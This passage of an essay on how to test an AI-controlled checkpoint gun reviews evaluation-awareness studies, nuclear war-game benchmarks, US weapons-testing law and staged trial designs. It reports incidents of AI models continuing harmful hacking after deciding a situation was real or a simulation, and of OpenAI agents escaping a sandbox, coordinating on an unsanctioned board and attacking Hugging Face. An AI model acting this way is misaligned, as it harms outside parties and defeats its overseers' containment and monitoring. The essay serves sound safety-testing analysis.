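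In another incident, at AISI, the model had internet access by design, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Claude Mythos first ruled out one line of attack because it would cause real harm. It then went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation, concluded that the consequences were real, and continued anyway.

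Models in the experiments on blackmail and covert actions thus showed more restraint when they thought they were being tested, but in some of these incidents models used that belief to excuse harm. A plausible explanation is that a model has a reason to behave well if it suspects that its ethics are being tested, but will assume it is supposed to hack if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise.

An armed guard could take a range trial for a test of restraint, and spare role players whom it would shoot on the road, or for target practice, and shoot people whom it would otherwise spare. If it gave an order to fire on a family in a minibus during the trial, that would therefore be weaker evidence of how it would act on the market road than it first appears. The order would still be a good reason to keep the guard off the road, since these incidents show that a system can mistake the real world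 for an exercise.

Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of simulated runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they had first written that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do on the real internet.

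### War games without a war

Several teams have tested the military judgement of language models by having them play out international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations, each run by a copy of the same model. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, showed some escalation, even in a scenario that began without any conflict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

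Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models on 400 expert-written scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The models differed considerably in how readily they recommended escalation, and they tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield. No model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline.

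None of these studies told some models that the crisis was a game and others that it was real, so they provide no evidence on whether models act differently when they believe a situation is real. The rates of nuclear use also do not predict what the same models would do with actual missiles, because the only penalties for a nuclear strike in such a game are those set by the rules, and a model may be trying to win, as players of strategy games usually do.

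A game with no consequences is much better for comparisons within the game than for predicting real behaviour. If GPT-5.2 becomes more aggressive under a deadline while everything else stays the same, the artificial setting is less of a problem because it was the same in both conditions. The same holds for comparisons between people and machines. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no real consequences for either group. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions and strategic tendencies.

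Testers could use the same method as these games to learn whether the guard on the market road shoots sooner when the warning distance is shorter or when it has a report of a recent bombing. The games' results are less relevant to the guard, because a president weighing a nuclear strike over several turns faces a very different decision from a guard that has six seconds to judge a minibus.

### Has anyone isolated real capability?

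The best evidence that behavior depends on whether a situation is believed to be real comes from experiments by Schoen and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, which directly manipulated models' awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's re-runs support a narrower claim, since Mythos 5 responded to evidence that the situation was real only when that evidence was overwhelming. The blackmail figures are striking but correlational. In people, both laboratory experiments show that choices that seem real can differ from imagined ones, though each experiment changed more than what participants believed.

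To isolate the effect of real capability, a study would instead have to compare two conditions in which the subject holds the same belief about whether the situation is real, but harm is possible in only one. Such comparisons are rare, as sorting the cases by belief and danger shows.

| | Subject took the situation to be real | Subject took it to be imaginary, a test or an exercise |
|---|---|---|
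| **Harm was possible** | Claude Opus 4.7 in the Anthropic incidents; Claude Mythos at the end of the AISI incident | Claude Mythos 5 in the Anthropic incidents, by its own account |
| **Harm was impossible** | Live choices in Bostyn and colleagues and FeldmanHall and colleagues, though some participants had doubts; blackmail runs that Claude Opus 4 called real | Written versions of the same choices; blackmail runs that Claude Opus 4 called a test; the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident |

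All the controlled comparisons are in the bottom row. The top row contains only incidents that nobody designed as experiments on belief. The closest thing to a test of real capability is in the right-hand column, where Mythos 5 did serious harm on the live internet and then did much the same in most runs of a simulated copy. This is consistent with the live connection making no difference by itself. But one real run is too little to compare with the rate across simulated runs, and the copy may have differed from the original in ways that mattered.

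In a cleaner experiment, engineers would start the checkpoint guard many times from the same saved state, with the same camera footage and status messages, on an empty range. The gun would have its firing pin in only half of the runs. The engineers would then compare the guard's decisions between the two groups, up to the first order to fire.

The software's decisions would almost certainly differ by no more than chance between the two halves, because it would receive the same inputs in both. If they differed by more, some sign of the missing pin must have reached those inputs, and engineers could look for it and remove it.

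## When do military tests use live weapons, and what do they measure?

Armed forces fire live weapons in tests mainly to learn whether the weapons work and what they do to a target. They mostly use other methods to test decisions about when to fire. American law reflects this division. Congress has partly defined what makes a test "realistic", and neither of its two main provisions on the subject requires placing people in the line of fire of a loaded weapon.

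### Realistic combat conditions

An operational test tries out a complete system in the field. The U.S. Code's *10 U.S.C. § 139* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". An archived page from the Pentagon's testing office, *Title 10 US Code*, gives a version that also mentions "typical military users". In a test of the AI guard on the market road, ordinary soldiers would therefore set it up and supervise it, rather than the engineers who built it.

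Under Section 4171 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond its first small production batches until the initial operational test is complete. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Afterwards, the Director reports to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do when the weapon is used in combat.

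Section 4171 does not require live ammunition in an operational test. An advocate of real stakes could cite the law's refusal to accept computer modelling or simulation alone, but a trial with ordinary soldiers, real cars and a disabled gun would already go well beyond modelling. The Director would have to judge whether it went far enough, much as missile engineers had to judge what they could infer about a nuclear war from a flight over the Pacific.

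The law also has gaps. It restricts production rather than use, so the Pentagon can field a weapon before the full production decision. The Director must then report on the testing as soon as practicable. An army's purchase of 200 cheap guards might also be too small to count as a major programme.

### Shooting at the system, and shooting with it

Section 4172 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* covers live-fire tests, which use live ammunition. It requires realistic survivability tests for major systems that have features to protect their users in combat, and realistic lethality tests for missiles and major munitions programmes.

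In a survivability test, testers fire the munitions that an enemy would probably use at a system "configured for combat", meaning loaded with all the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would normally carry. These materials matter because a vehicle full of fuel and ammunition may burn or explode where an empty one would only have a hole in it. Testers are mainly concerned with how many of the system's users an attack could injure or kill. They must run the test early enough for engineers to correct any flaws before production grows.

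If the army put the AI guard through this test, somebody would shoot at it. Its gun would be loaded only so that testers could see what happened to the ammunition, and the guard would have no decisions to make. The law might not even require the test, because a robot with no crew may have no features that protect a user. The Secretary of Defense could still choose to bring the robot under the law.

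In a lethality test, testers fire the munition or missile being evaluated at suitable targets, which must be configured for combat. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) says such testing covers how many weapons it takes to achieve the desired effect. The evaluation also includes collateral damage where relevant.

For the guard, testers might fire at a parked minibus on a range to learn whether a burst stops the engine and whether rounds pass through the bodywork towards the market stalls behind. These measurements matter for judgement, because nobody can weigh the danger to people behind a car without knowing how far the bullets travel. But they describe only the gun and the minibus, so testers would get the same results if a technician pulled the trigger.

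Congress does not always require live fire, even for testing physical damage. The Secretary of Defense can waive the tests after certifying to Congress that live fire would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and must explain how the Pentagon will evaluate the weapon instead. One permitted alternative combines shots at individual components with design analysis, simulation and combat data. The President can suspend the whole provision during war or mobilisation.

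Britain has no comparable statute. Its Ministry of Defence sets testing requirements mainly through its own policies, including JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI. The ministry can relax those policies itself, whereas the Pentagon needs a waiver, a wartime suspension or a new law to avoid the requirements of section 4172.

### What counts as sufficient confidence

The two statutes apply to weapons in general. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies specifically to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Alongside a separate procedure for senior approval, it requires realistic testing both during development and in operational conditions, however the Pentagon buys the weapon. A cheap guard could therefore fall outside section 4171 but still be subject to the directive.

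Testing, training and doctrine must together provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. They must provide the same confidence that it will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input, and that it is robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

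The 2012 version of the directive used "ensure" where the 2023 version has "provide sufficient confidence". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, calls the new wording a softer requirement. He does not say whether the change was a mistake.

There is a good case for the new wording, because no finite test can ensure that a guard will never shoot a family in a minibus, so testers could not meet the old standard. But what counts as "sufficient confidence" depends on who is deciding. The directive sets no maximum rate of wrongful shootings, though it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, so a guard beside a crowded market should need stronger evidence than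 a gun that shoots at incoming rockets over an empty sea.

Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. It expressly does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking, so a guard that let every car bomb through would do badly by this standard.

An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objthat commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition is easy to apply to a drone that hits the wrong tank, but harder to apply at a checkpoint, where the commander may have ordered the guard to stop "threatening" vehicles without defining "threatening". If the guard shoots a frightened driver who fits the description, testers could disagree about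 whether the commander intended the driver as a target.

The directive's demand for an adaptive enemy is probably its most useful contribution to a test of judgement. If role players discover that the guard relaxes when a car has a child's seat in the back, the one playing the bomber can bring a child's seat on the next run. Testers can do this without live ammunition, but they need inventive opponents and enough runs for those opponents to learn.

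The directive also requires new tests when the software changes after the initial operational test, to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. This is sensible for a guard whose software might change every month, because an update can change its decisions without changing the gun.

The 2023 wording may be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

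### Testing the software without firing

In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued more detailed rules for AI in Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Testing plans must include modelling and simulation to support, among other things, tests of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". A suicide bombing at a checkpoint is one example, since a guard on the market road might wait years for a real attacker, and using one in a test would be too dangerous.

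The manual treats simulation as a complement to live data, which is consistent with the rule against relying on simulation alone. It also tells testers to connect real equipment to simulated surroundings to explore failures safely. Live data does not require a live weapon. For example, a camera filming real cars produces live data even if the gun beside it cannot fire.

Much of the testing checks how the software interprets sensor data. Testers must keep an independent set of examples hidden from the developers. It should include ordinary situations, unfamiliar ones and misleading inputs, and may mix real and artificial data. For the guard, the set might contain recordings of wedding convoys or cars with broken headlights. Keeping the set secret stops developers from training the guard on the answers, but a sophisticated model could still detect that it was being tested.

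The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures of an AI model's performance. Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real threats it catches. Suppose one of the guard's 7,300 encounters in a year is a real attack, and compare two guards. The first never fires, while the second shoots the attacker but also shoots at three innocent drivers.

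| | Never fires | Fires at the attacker and three innocent drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| Precision | Undefined, because it raised no alarms | 25% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy is almost useless here because a guard that lets in a bomb scores nearly the same as one that shoots at three innocent people. Precision and recall clearly distinguish the two guards, but a well-timed warning doesn't improve either score, and a shot at an innocent driver counts the same whether the guard had one second to decide or ten.

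The manual also calls for tests beyond these scores, and live rounds would add little to any of them. Operational testers must consider whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They must also consider how often the system performs unintended tasks. If engineers compress the software to fit a smaller computer, testers must account for the effects, since the version on the robot may not behave like the one in the laboratory.

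The term "live fire" now covers some tests in which nothing is fired. For AI systems, the manual requires survivability and lethality testing to include attacks on the software, such as poisoning its training data or deceiving its sensors. Sticking a pattern on a car to make the guard mistake it for an ambulance would be part of a live-fire programme.

### The systems that the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 mainly covers supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which includes the large language models behind today's AI agents. According to the manual, it will be updated once testing procedures for these systems mature.

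The manual covers image classifiers well, but it excludes most of the systems that might suspect a test, which is a problem for the argument about real stakes. Directive 3000.09 has no such exclusion, so its general requirement for realistic testing still applies to an autonomous weapon built on a language model. But the manual doesn't give detailed instructions for testing that weapon.

The exclusion may still be in force, but the evidence is weak. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no revision of the manual's parent instruction between December 2024 and April 2026, but it also omits the release of the manual itself.

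The Pentagon has since added guidance in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers the stage when engineers are still developing a system and can change it most easily. Three months later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, concluded that the Pentagon still needed to update its testing policies to support its modernisation efforts.

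### Missiles, trucks and simulated threats

Some trials in 2026 have used live weapons, and others have used simulated ones. An uncrewed combat aircraft fired a real air-to-air missile. A system from Scout AI, an American defence company, struck an empty truck. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had ground vehicles engage simulated threats.

A missile launch shows that the aircraft can release the weapon safely and, if the missile hits, that the aircraft and missile work together. It is evidence of the software's judgement only if the software, rather than a person, decided to fire, and only to the extent that there was a plausible reason not to. A test with one obvious target in an empty sky therefore provides little evidence of judgement.

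The strike on the truck has the same limitation. It shows that the system can find and hit a truck, and what the weapon does to it. It doesn't show what the system would have done if a driver had climbed in a moment before the strike. To learn that, testers could repeat the scene with an inert drone and a realistic dummy that gets into the cab at different moments. They could record many decisions using one truck and compare how late the system would still call off the attack.

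Of the three approaches, DARPA's is probably the best suited to testing judgement. Because the threats are simulated, testers can add a harmless vehicle to the scene or make an attacker surrender, then run the test again. How much they learn depends on how varied the scenes are, because a vehicle that faces only enemies can score perfectly by shooting at everything.

### Nine deaths at Lohatla

A closed range protects the public, but the people working on it are still in danger. On 12 October 2007, the South African army was holding a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, its training ground in the Northern Cape, when a computerised Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned. The gun, which had two 35-millimetre barrels, swung away from its target area and fired on the soldiers around it, killing nine and injuring 14.

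People first suspected the gun's software, and the Lohatla accident became a standard warning about robotic weapons. The military's inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. If that is right, the accident mainly shows that a gun can kill people when no person or machine has decided to shoot them, and it is poor evidence that an AI will choose the wrong target.

A test of judgement would not have revealed the fault. The guard's software could make the right decision in each of its 7,300 yearly encounters, and the gun could still kill someone if its mounting failed during firing. Engineers have to look for that kind of fault by inspecting and firing the gun.

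The accident is a good reason to keep that work separate from the test of judgement. When engineers test the gun, they can clear everyone out of its reach, including the area behind it, and fire by remote control. A test of judgement needs drivers and pedestrians close to the guard, because the guard has to interpret their behaviour. Combining the two would put role players within reach of a gun whose mechanical faults the engineers were still trying to find.

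## How can a trial be realistic if the system cannot kill?

Most of a checkpoint encounter happens before anyone fires. As the car approaches, the guard estimates its speed, warns the driver, perhaps drops the barrier, and only then decides whether to shoot. Testers can keep nearly all of that real and replace the shot. They can do this in at least six ways, each of which leaves out something different. A careful trial of the guard on the market road would therefore use them in turn, starting with those that cannot hurt anyone.

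### Replayed and simulated encounters

The cheapest method is to feed the guard's decision software recorded video of real roads, or computer-generated traffic. Only the software's decisions are real, so nobody is at risk, even in a simulated bombing.

Recorded drivers don't respond to the guard. If it orders one to stop, he carries on as he did when he was filmed, so a recording is a fair test only up to the guard's first warning. Simulated drivers can respond, but only in ways a programmer thought of. In its September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense calls the mismatch between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap". It recommends running the exact software the real system will use, where practical, and checking the simulation against physical tests.

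The guidebook also warns that some decision software runs realistically only at normal speed. This is a minor problem for the guard, because a year's 7,300 encounters, at 30 seconds each, would take about 61 hours, and 20 copies running at the same time would finish in about three.

Simulation is most useful for varying the details. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. One reason is that small changes in input can change a model's output, making it hard to generalise from particular tests. A guard that spares a white minibus might shoot at a grey one. In simulation, testers can run the same approach a thousand times, changing one detail each time. The guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions, so it has much the same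 gap as the Pentagon's manual on operational testing.

Testers also need to know which answer is right. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the requirements for autonomous systems do not define ethical behaviour in testable terms. To address part of this problem, its research agency, DARPA (2024), announced seven contracts in December 2024 under ASIMOV, a programme that aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. One contractor will build modelling environments to explore difficult scenarios, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. These announcements describe aims rather than results. A good measure of difficulty would help, because a guard could get 99 percent of easy scenes right and still fail on hard ones.

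Researchers have published more on medical triage, the choice of which casualty to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents written scenarios that each test mainly one attribute of a decision-maker, such as fairness or risk aversion. The model must pick the answer that fits the attribute it was told to show. In a demonstration from *ALIGN* (2025), an AI with no special instructions treats a thief before another patient because the thief has the more serious injuries. The user can compare this choice with that of an AI told to weigh what people deserve.

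Testers could use this method on the guard by instructing it to be more or less cautious and checking that its decisions change accordingly and in no other way. But choosing between written answers is much easier than noticing within six seconds that there is a choice to make.

### Real equipment and simulated traffic

Military testers often combine live, virtual and constructive elements in one test. Live elements are real people using real equipment, virtual elements are real people using simulated equipment, and constructive elements are simulated people using simulated equipment. The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

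For the guard, engineers could set up the real machine beside a real barrier on a closed range and insert simulated vehicles into its camera feed. Someone at a driving simulator steers the minibus, while software controls the queue behind it. The sensing is then partly real and the decision-making fully real, but an order to fire is only recorded in a log. The driver can misunderstand the loudspeaker or ram the barrier at 60 kilometres an hour without getting hurt. Engineers also learn how quickly the real equipment responds, which matters because a car at that speed travels more than eight metres during a half-second delay.

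The weak point is the join between real and simulated images. A shadow that falls the wrong way could confuse the guard, or let a more capable system work out that the minibus isn't there. The only people at risk are staff who work near the moving barrier.

### Role players with laser gear

Armies have long trained soldiers with low-power lasers fixed to their rifles. When a soldier fires a blank, the laser sends a coded pulse, and sensors on the other side's vests and vehicles register a hit. With a laser in place of the guard's gun, real people can drive real cars up to the checkpoint. The guard still does real sensing and deciding, and testers can see whom it would have hit.

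The encounter can also continue after a shot. A driver whose vest has registered a hit slumps over the wheel, a passenger gets out with raised hands, and the guard has to decide whether to stop firing. But the beam is a poor substitute for a bullet, because leaves can block it and it never passes through a minibus into the market stall behind.

The role players still face moving cars and a working barrier. One precaution is runtime assurance, the Department of Defense's term for using a simple, predictable program that monitors the AI and can override it. Such a program could hold the barrier up whenever a sensor detects someone underneath. The department acknowledges that the boundary of safe behaviour is hard to define, but defining it is much easier for a barrier than for a decision to shoot.

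Role players also don't panic as a real crowd does, with people pushing, falling and running the wrong way. Someone who is paid to run from a laser will probably only jog. Testers can make role players' behaviour more realistic by recruiting people who drive on such roads, paying them a bonus for getting through quickly, and replacing them before they learn the routine. In the money experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, added detail brought imagined choices closer to real ones, which suggests that this would help.

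A trial in which an automated guard cannot kill would not produce terror, and testers could not ethically try to produce it. Loading the gun would add little unless it went off, because the worst panic would follow a shot. It would be better to design the guard to hold fire and hand over to soldiers whenever a crowd starts to run. Testers could use film of real stampedes to check that it does so.

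### A gun that cannot fire

An AI guard fitted with a laser in place of its gun may be able to detect that it has training gear. Engineers can instead use the real gun, unloaded and without its firing pin, and keep the status messages the system receives the same as for a working gun. The system then senses, decides and aims as it would with a live weapon, and its order to fire is recorded.

A trial should record what the system perceived and how it reached its decision, as well as the order it gave. The Department of Defense recommends building in this recording, which it calls "cognitive instrumentation", so that testers can tell a faulty sensor from poor training or a bad algorithm. Suppose the guard orders fire on a car with a rolled-up carpet on its roof. If the log shows that it mistook the carpet for a rocket launcher, engineers need to improve its recognition. If it recognised the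 carpet and ordered fire anyway, the fault is in how it decides to fire. Engineers can also combine the recorded aim with measurements from live-fire tests to estimate whom the burst would have hit.

This method does not show what would have happened after the shot. Also, a guard that remembers its gun not firing in an earlier run will know what to expect in the next one. Engineers can erase the guard's memory between runs, but if it will keep its memory in service, the system they test is somewhat different from the one that will be deployed.

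The role players are in danger if someone leaves a live round in the gun. The guard's display always shows a working weapon, so staff cannot use the display to check whether the gun is loaded. Someone has to inspect the gun by hand before each session, and live ammunition should stay off the site.

Engineers could avoid that danger by running the software on hardware that was never a weapon. The Department of Defense describes such stand-ins for aircraft, ranging from a foam hobby plane to an experimental fighter jet. For the guard, a steel tube mounted on suitable motors might work. Nobody could load it by mistake, though it might turn and aim at a different speed from the real gun.

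### When isolation fails

A serious accident in July 2026 is a good reason not to leave the gun loaded and rely on software to block the order to fire, even though doing so could save engineers time.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in a closed environment when the agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, they had instructions to hack but not to leave the test or attack another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Of these, 688 joined the attack, according to The Standard's *Nearly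 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report*. Many wrote that it was not part of their test, and nearly all of them took part anyway.

In the Anthropic incidents, a configuration error had left internet access on, while OpenAI's agents worked around controls meant to contain them.

Hugging Face had no part in the test. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone noticing, and that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

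California sued OpenAI in November over its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened them and that the suit singled it out over a problem other laboratories share, as NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The state also alleges that another agent escaped in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected that escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours. No court has yet ruled on the suit or its allegations.

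The checkpoint guard differs from OpenAI's agents, which were skilled hackers on a hacking test, where the main model involved was running with reduced safeguards. The guard may have neither the ability nor any reason to tamper with its own controls. But a software block can also fail because of an ordinary bug or a careless update, and here that failure could kill a driver. Removing the weapon's firing pin is safer because no message can put it back.

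Removing the pin makes only one gun safe. If the guard is connected to the mission's network, it might affect equipment that nobody considered part of the trial, possibly including another guard's gun, so engineers should disconnect it from the network and carry the logs out by hand. The September allegation, if true, is a reason to cut the guard's power automatically at the first sign of trouble, before anyone has reviewed what happened.

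### What if the guard suspects that the gun is disabled?

A guard built on a language model may infer that its gun is probably disabled, even if engineers hide this well, and experiments on evaluation awareness suggest that this could change its behaviour. Testers can reduce the clues and, on an empty range, compare the guard's decisions with and without the firing pin. Neither precaution shows whether the guard infers that the people in front of it are role players.

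Reviewers of the guard's trial should watch the footage and decide whether the shot was justified before they read the guard's explanation. That explanation would not settle the question, since Anthropic found that a model's stated beliefs can be biased towards finishing its task. Another AI's judgment would not settle it either. METR used AI models to help analyse what OpenAI's agents had done, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

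The mission could also buy a simpler guard that recognises vehicles and follows fixed rules. It would handle a funeral procession less well, but its behaviour wouldn't depend on whether it judged the mourners to be actors, so results from the range would be much easier to trust. That may be worth some loss of flexibility.

The pretence creates its own risks. If engineers routinely send false status messages, later models may learn from published accounts to treat any gun reported as working as a probable dummy. An AI guard that did this with a loaded gun would be very dangerous. Soldiers might also start to doubt the displays they depend on.

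Engineers could avoid some of this deception by telling the guard that its gun is disabled in some sessions, that it won't know which, and that it should always treat the gun as loaded, as soldiers learn to do with their rifles. This is true as long as the programme includes live fire on an empty range. A clever system might still work out that the gun is disabled whenever people are present. It is hard to say how much this kind of deception harms later trust, but it seems a smaller risk than a loaded gun among people who could be shot.

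### Shadow mode beside soldiers

In shadow mode, soldiers run the checkpoint and the AI guard's choices have no effect. Its sensing is still completely real, and its decisions are real in the sense that it has to choose. The trial can show how often real traffic, including surprises, would have led it to shoot someone.

The drivers respond to the soldiers, not to the guard, so each disagreement between the guard and a soldier cuts the test short. Suppose the guard would have dropped the barrier at 60 metres, but a soldier shouts and the driver stops. The rest of the encounter is then evidence only about the soldier's choice, so the guard has to start again from the current scene.

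The guard might also do well by copying the soldiers. If its video shows a soldier raising his rifle, it may treat that as a sign of danger and appear to have good judgement of its own. Testers can hide the soldiers from the video, or count only the decisions the guard makes before the soldiers react.

The guard cannot shoot anyone in this arrangement, but road users still face armed soldiers, and its cameras film people who have not agreed to take part. The soldiers must not see its choices until their shift is over. If a screen shows "fire" during the shift, it could lead a nervous soldier to shoot, so the trial is no longer in shadow mode.

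Shadow mode uses real drivers instead of the role players on the range, but a capable guard will notice that its orders do nothing. On the range, it may believe that its gun works. The mission could combine real drivers with a believable gun by letting the guard run the loudspeaker and the barrier on the market road with its gun disabled, while soldiers with rifles cover it. A badly timed barrier could then hurt a bystander, so the mission would need a strong reason to take this step.

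### A soldier who releases each shot

In the last arrangement, the gun is loaded but fires only if the guard requests a shot and a soldier releases it. Sensing and firing are real, but the guard cannot kill by its own command alone, so it does not have real lethal capability in the strict sense. Everyone on the road is still in front of a loaded gun. The release should be a physical switch in the firing circuit, for the same reason that the firing pin should be removed in the earlier steps.

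The trial can show whether the guard and the soldier work well together, but not how the guard would behave alone. It also depends on the soldier, who has at most four seconds to look, judge and press the switch if the guard uses two of its six seconds to warn and decide.

Soldiers might ignore the guard or trust it too much. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment, funded by the Australian Army, that found no sign of either. In 2024, they showed each of 81 officer cadets 12 short clips filmed with role players. The cadets aimed with a computer mouse, as if controlling a remote gun that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an object-recognition AI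 would produce, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. The object the stranger held mattered more. In one series of clips, cadets made more mistakes when it was a camera than when it was a rifle, which means they wrongly shot more often than they wrongly held fire.

The cadets may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and because they could see the person for themselves. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that soldiers would disregard a guard's advice in service.

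Two other experiments found the opposite problem. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes simulations in which people judged whether someone was an enemy or a civilian, then could change their minds after hearing from a robot. The robot's advice was random, and it reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent. People reversed their decision more readily when they had first identified an enemy than when they had identified a civilian. At a checkpoint, people who trusted a bad guard would therefore be more likely to spare an enemy than to kill a civilian.

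The two results may be compatible. The Australian labels were one more thing on a screen, while the robot responded directly to a choice a person had just made. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, also reports that people tend to welcome automation for routine tasks and resist it for tasks that call for judgement. Releasing a shot calls for judgement, but a soldier who has just spotted a distant car and isn't sure about it may be glad of an opinion.

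People have made fatal mistakes with automated weapons in war. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft in Iraq. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* cites both as cases of misreading information from automated systems.

Designers often assume that a person will correct the machine's errors, without checking that this works. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues write in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (2024) that the military testing community generally does not test this assumption effectively, and often overlooks the chance that a person will overrule a machine that was right. They point out that a system that is 95 percent reliable could do worse in practice than one that is 90 percent reliable, if people find its errors harder to fix. For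 example, if soldiers correct one in ten of the first system's errors, the team is right 95.5 percent of the time. If they correct seven in ten of the second system's errors, the team is right 97 percent of the time.

Testers can measure this for the guard by planting false requests. They make the guard ask to shoot an innocent driver and see whether the soldier refuses, then make it ask to shoot an attacker and see whether he agrees. Genuine requests should be very rare on a quiet road, so planted ones also keep the soldier alert. Testers have to disable the gun whenever they do this, because otherwise a soldier who gave the wrong answer would kill someone.

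### When to move on and when to stop

Before the trial begins, the mission needs to decide what would justify each new step and what would end the trial. The thresholds below are invented, and stricter ones might be better.

| Step | Move on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | 100,000 varied encounters produce no unjustified order to fire, and the guard stops 95 percent of attackers | Changing a car's colour turns "wait" into "fire" |
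| Real equipment, simulated traffic | The guard decides as it did in pure simulation in 500 matching scenes | Delays in the equipment leave no time for a warning |
| Role players with laser gear | In 500 attempts, role players cannot provoke a wrongful shot or get an attacker through | The barrier or a car hits someone |
| Disabled gun on the range | The guard's decisions match those in the laser trial | Anyone finds live ammunition on the site, or the guard tries to get round a control |
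| Shadow mode | Six months of traffic produce no unjustified order to fire | Soldiers see the guard's choices during a shift |
| Disabled gun on the market road | Drivers obey the guard's warnings as reliably as they obey a soldier's | The barrier injures someone, or soldiers stop covering the road themselves |
| Human release | With the gun still disabled, soldiers refuse 95 percent of planted wrongful requests and approve 95 percent of justified ones; only then does anyone load it | A soldier approves a wrongful shot, or the gun fires without a release |

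The first condition for moving on includes attackers, to catch cases where the guard wrongly holds back. Most of the conditions for stopping are single events. One live round on the range shows that the precautions have failed, however well the guard has behaved until then. Six months without an incident are much weaker evidence that the guard is reliable, since serious errors may be too rare to appear in so few encounters.

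After a stop, the guard should return to an earlier step rather than resume where it left off once engineers have fixed the fault. If its software changes, it should return to the first step. Testers can repeat the simulations overnight, but shadow mode takes another six months, so a mission that updates the software every month would never finish the trial. It would have to freeze the software until the trial ends, or accept that the version it puts on the road has never been there before.

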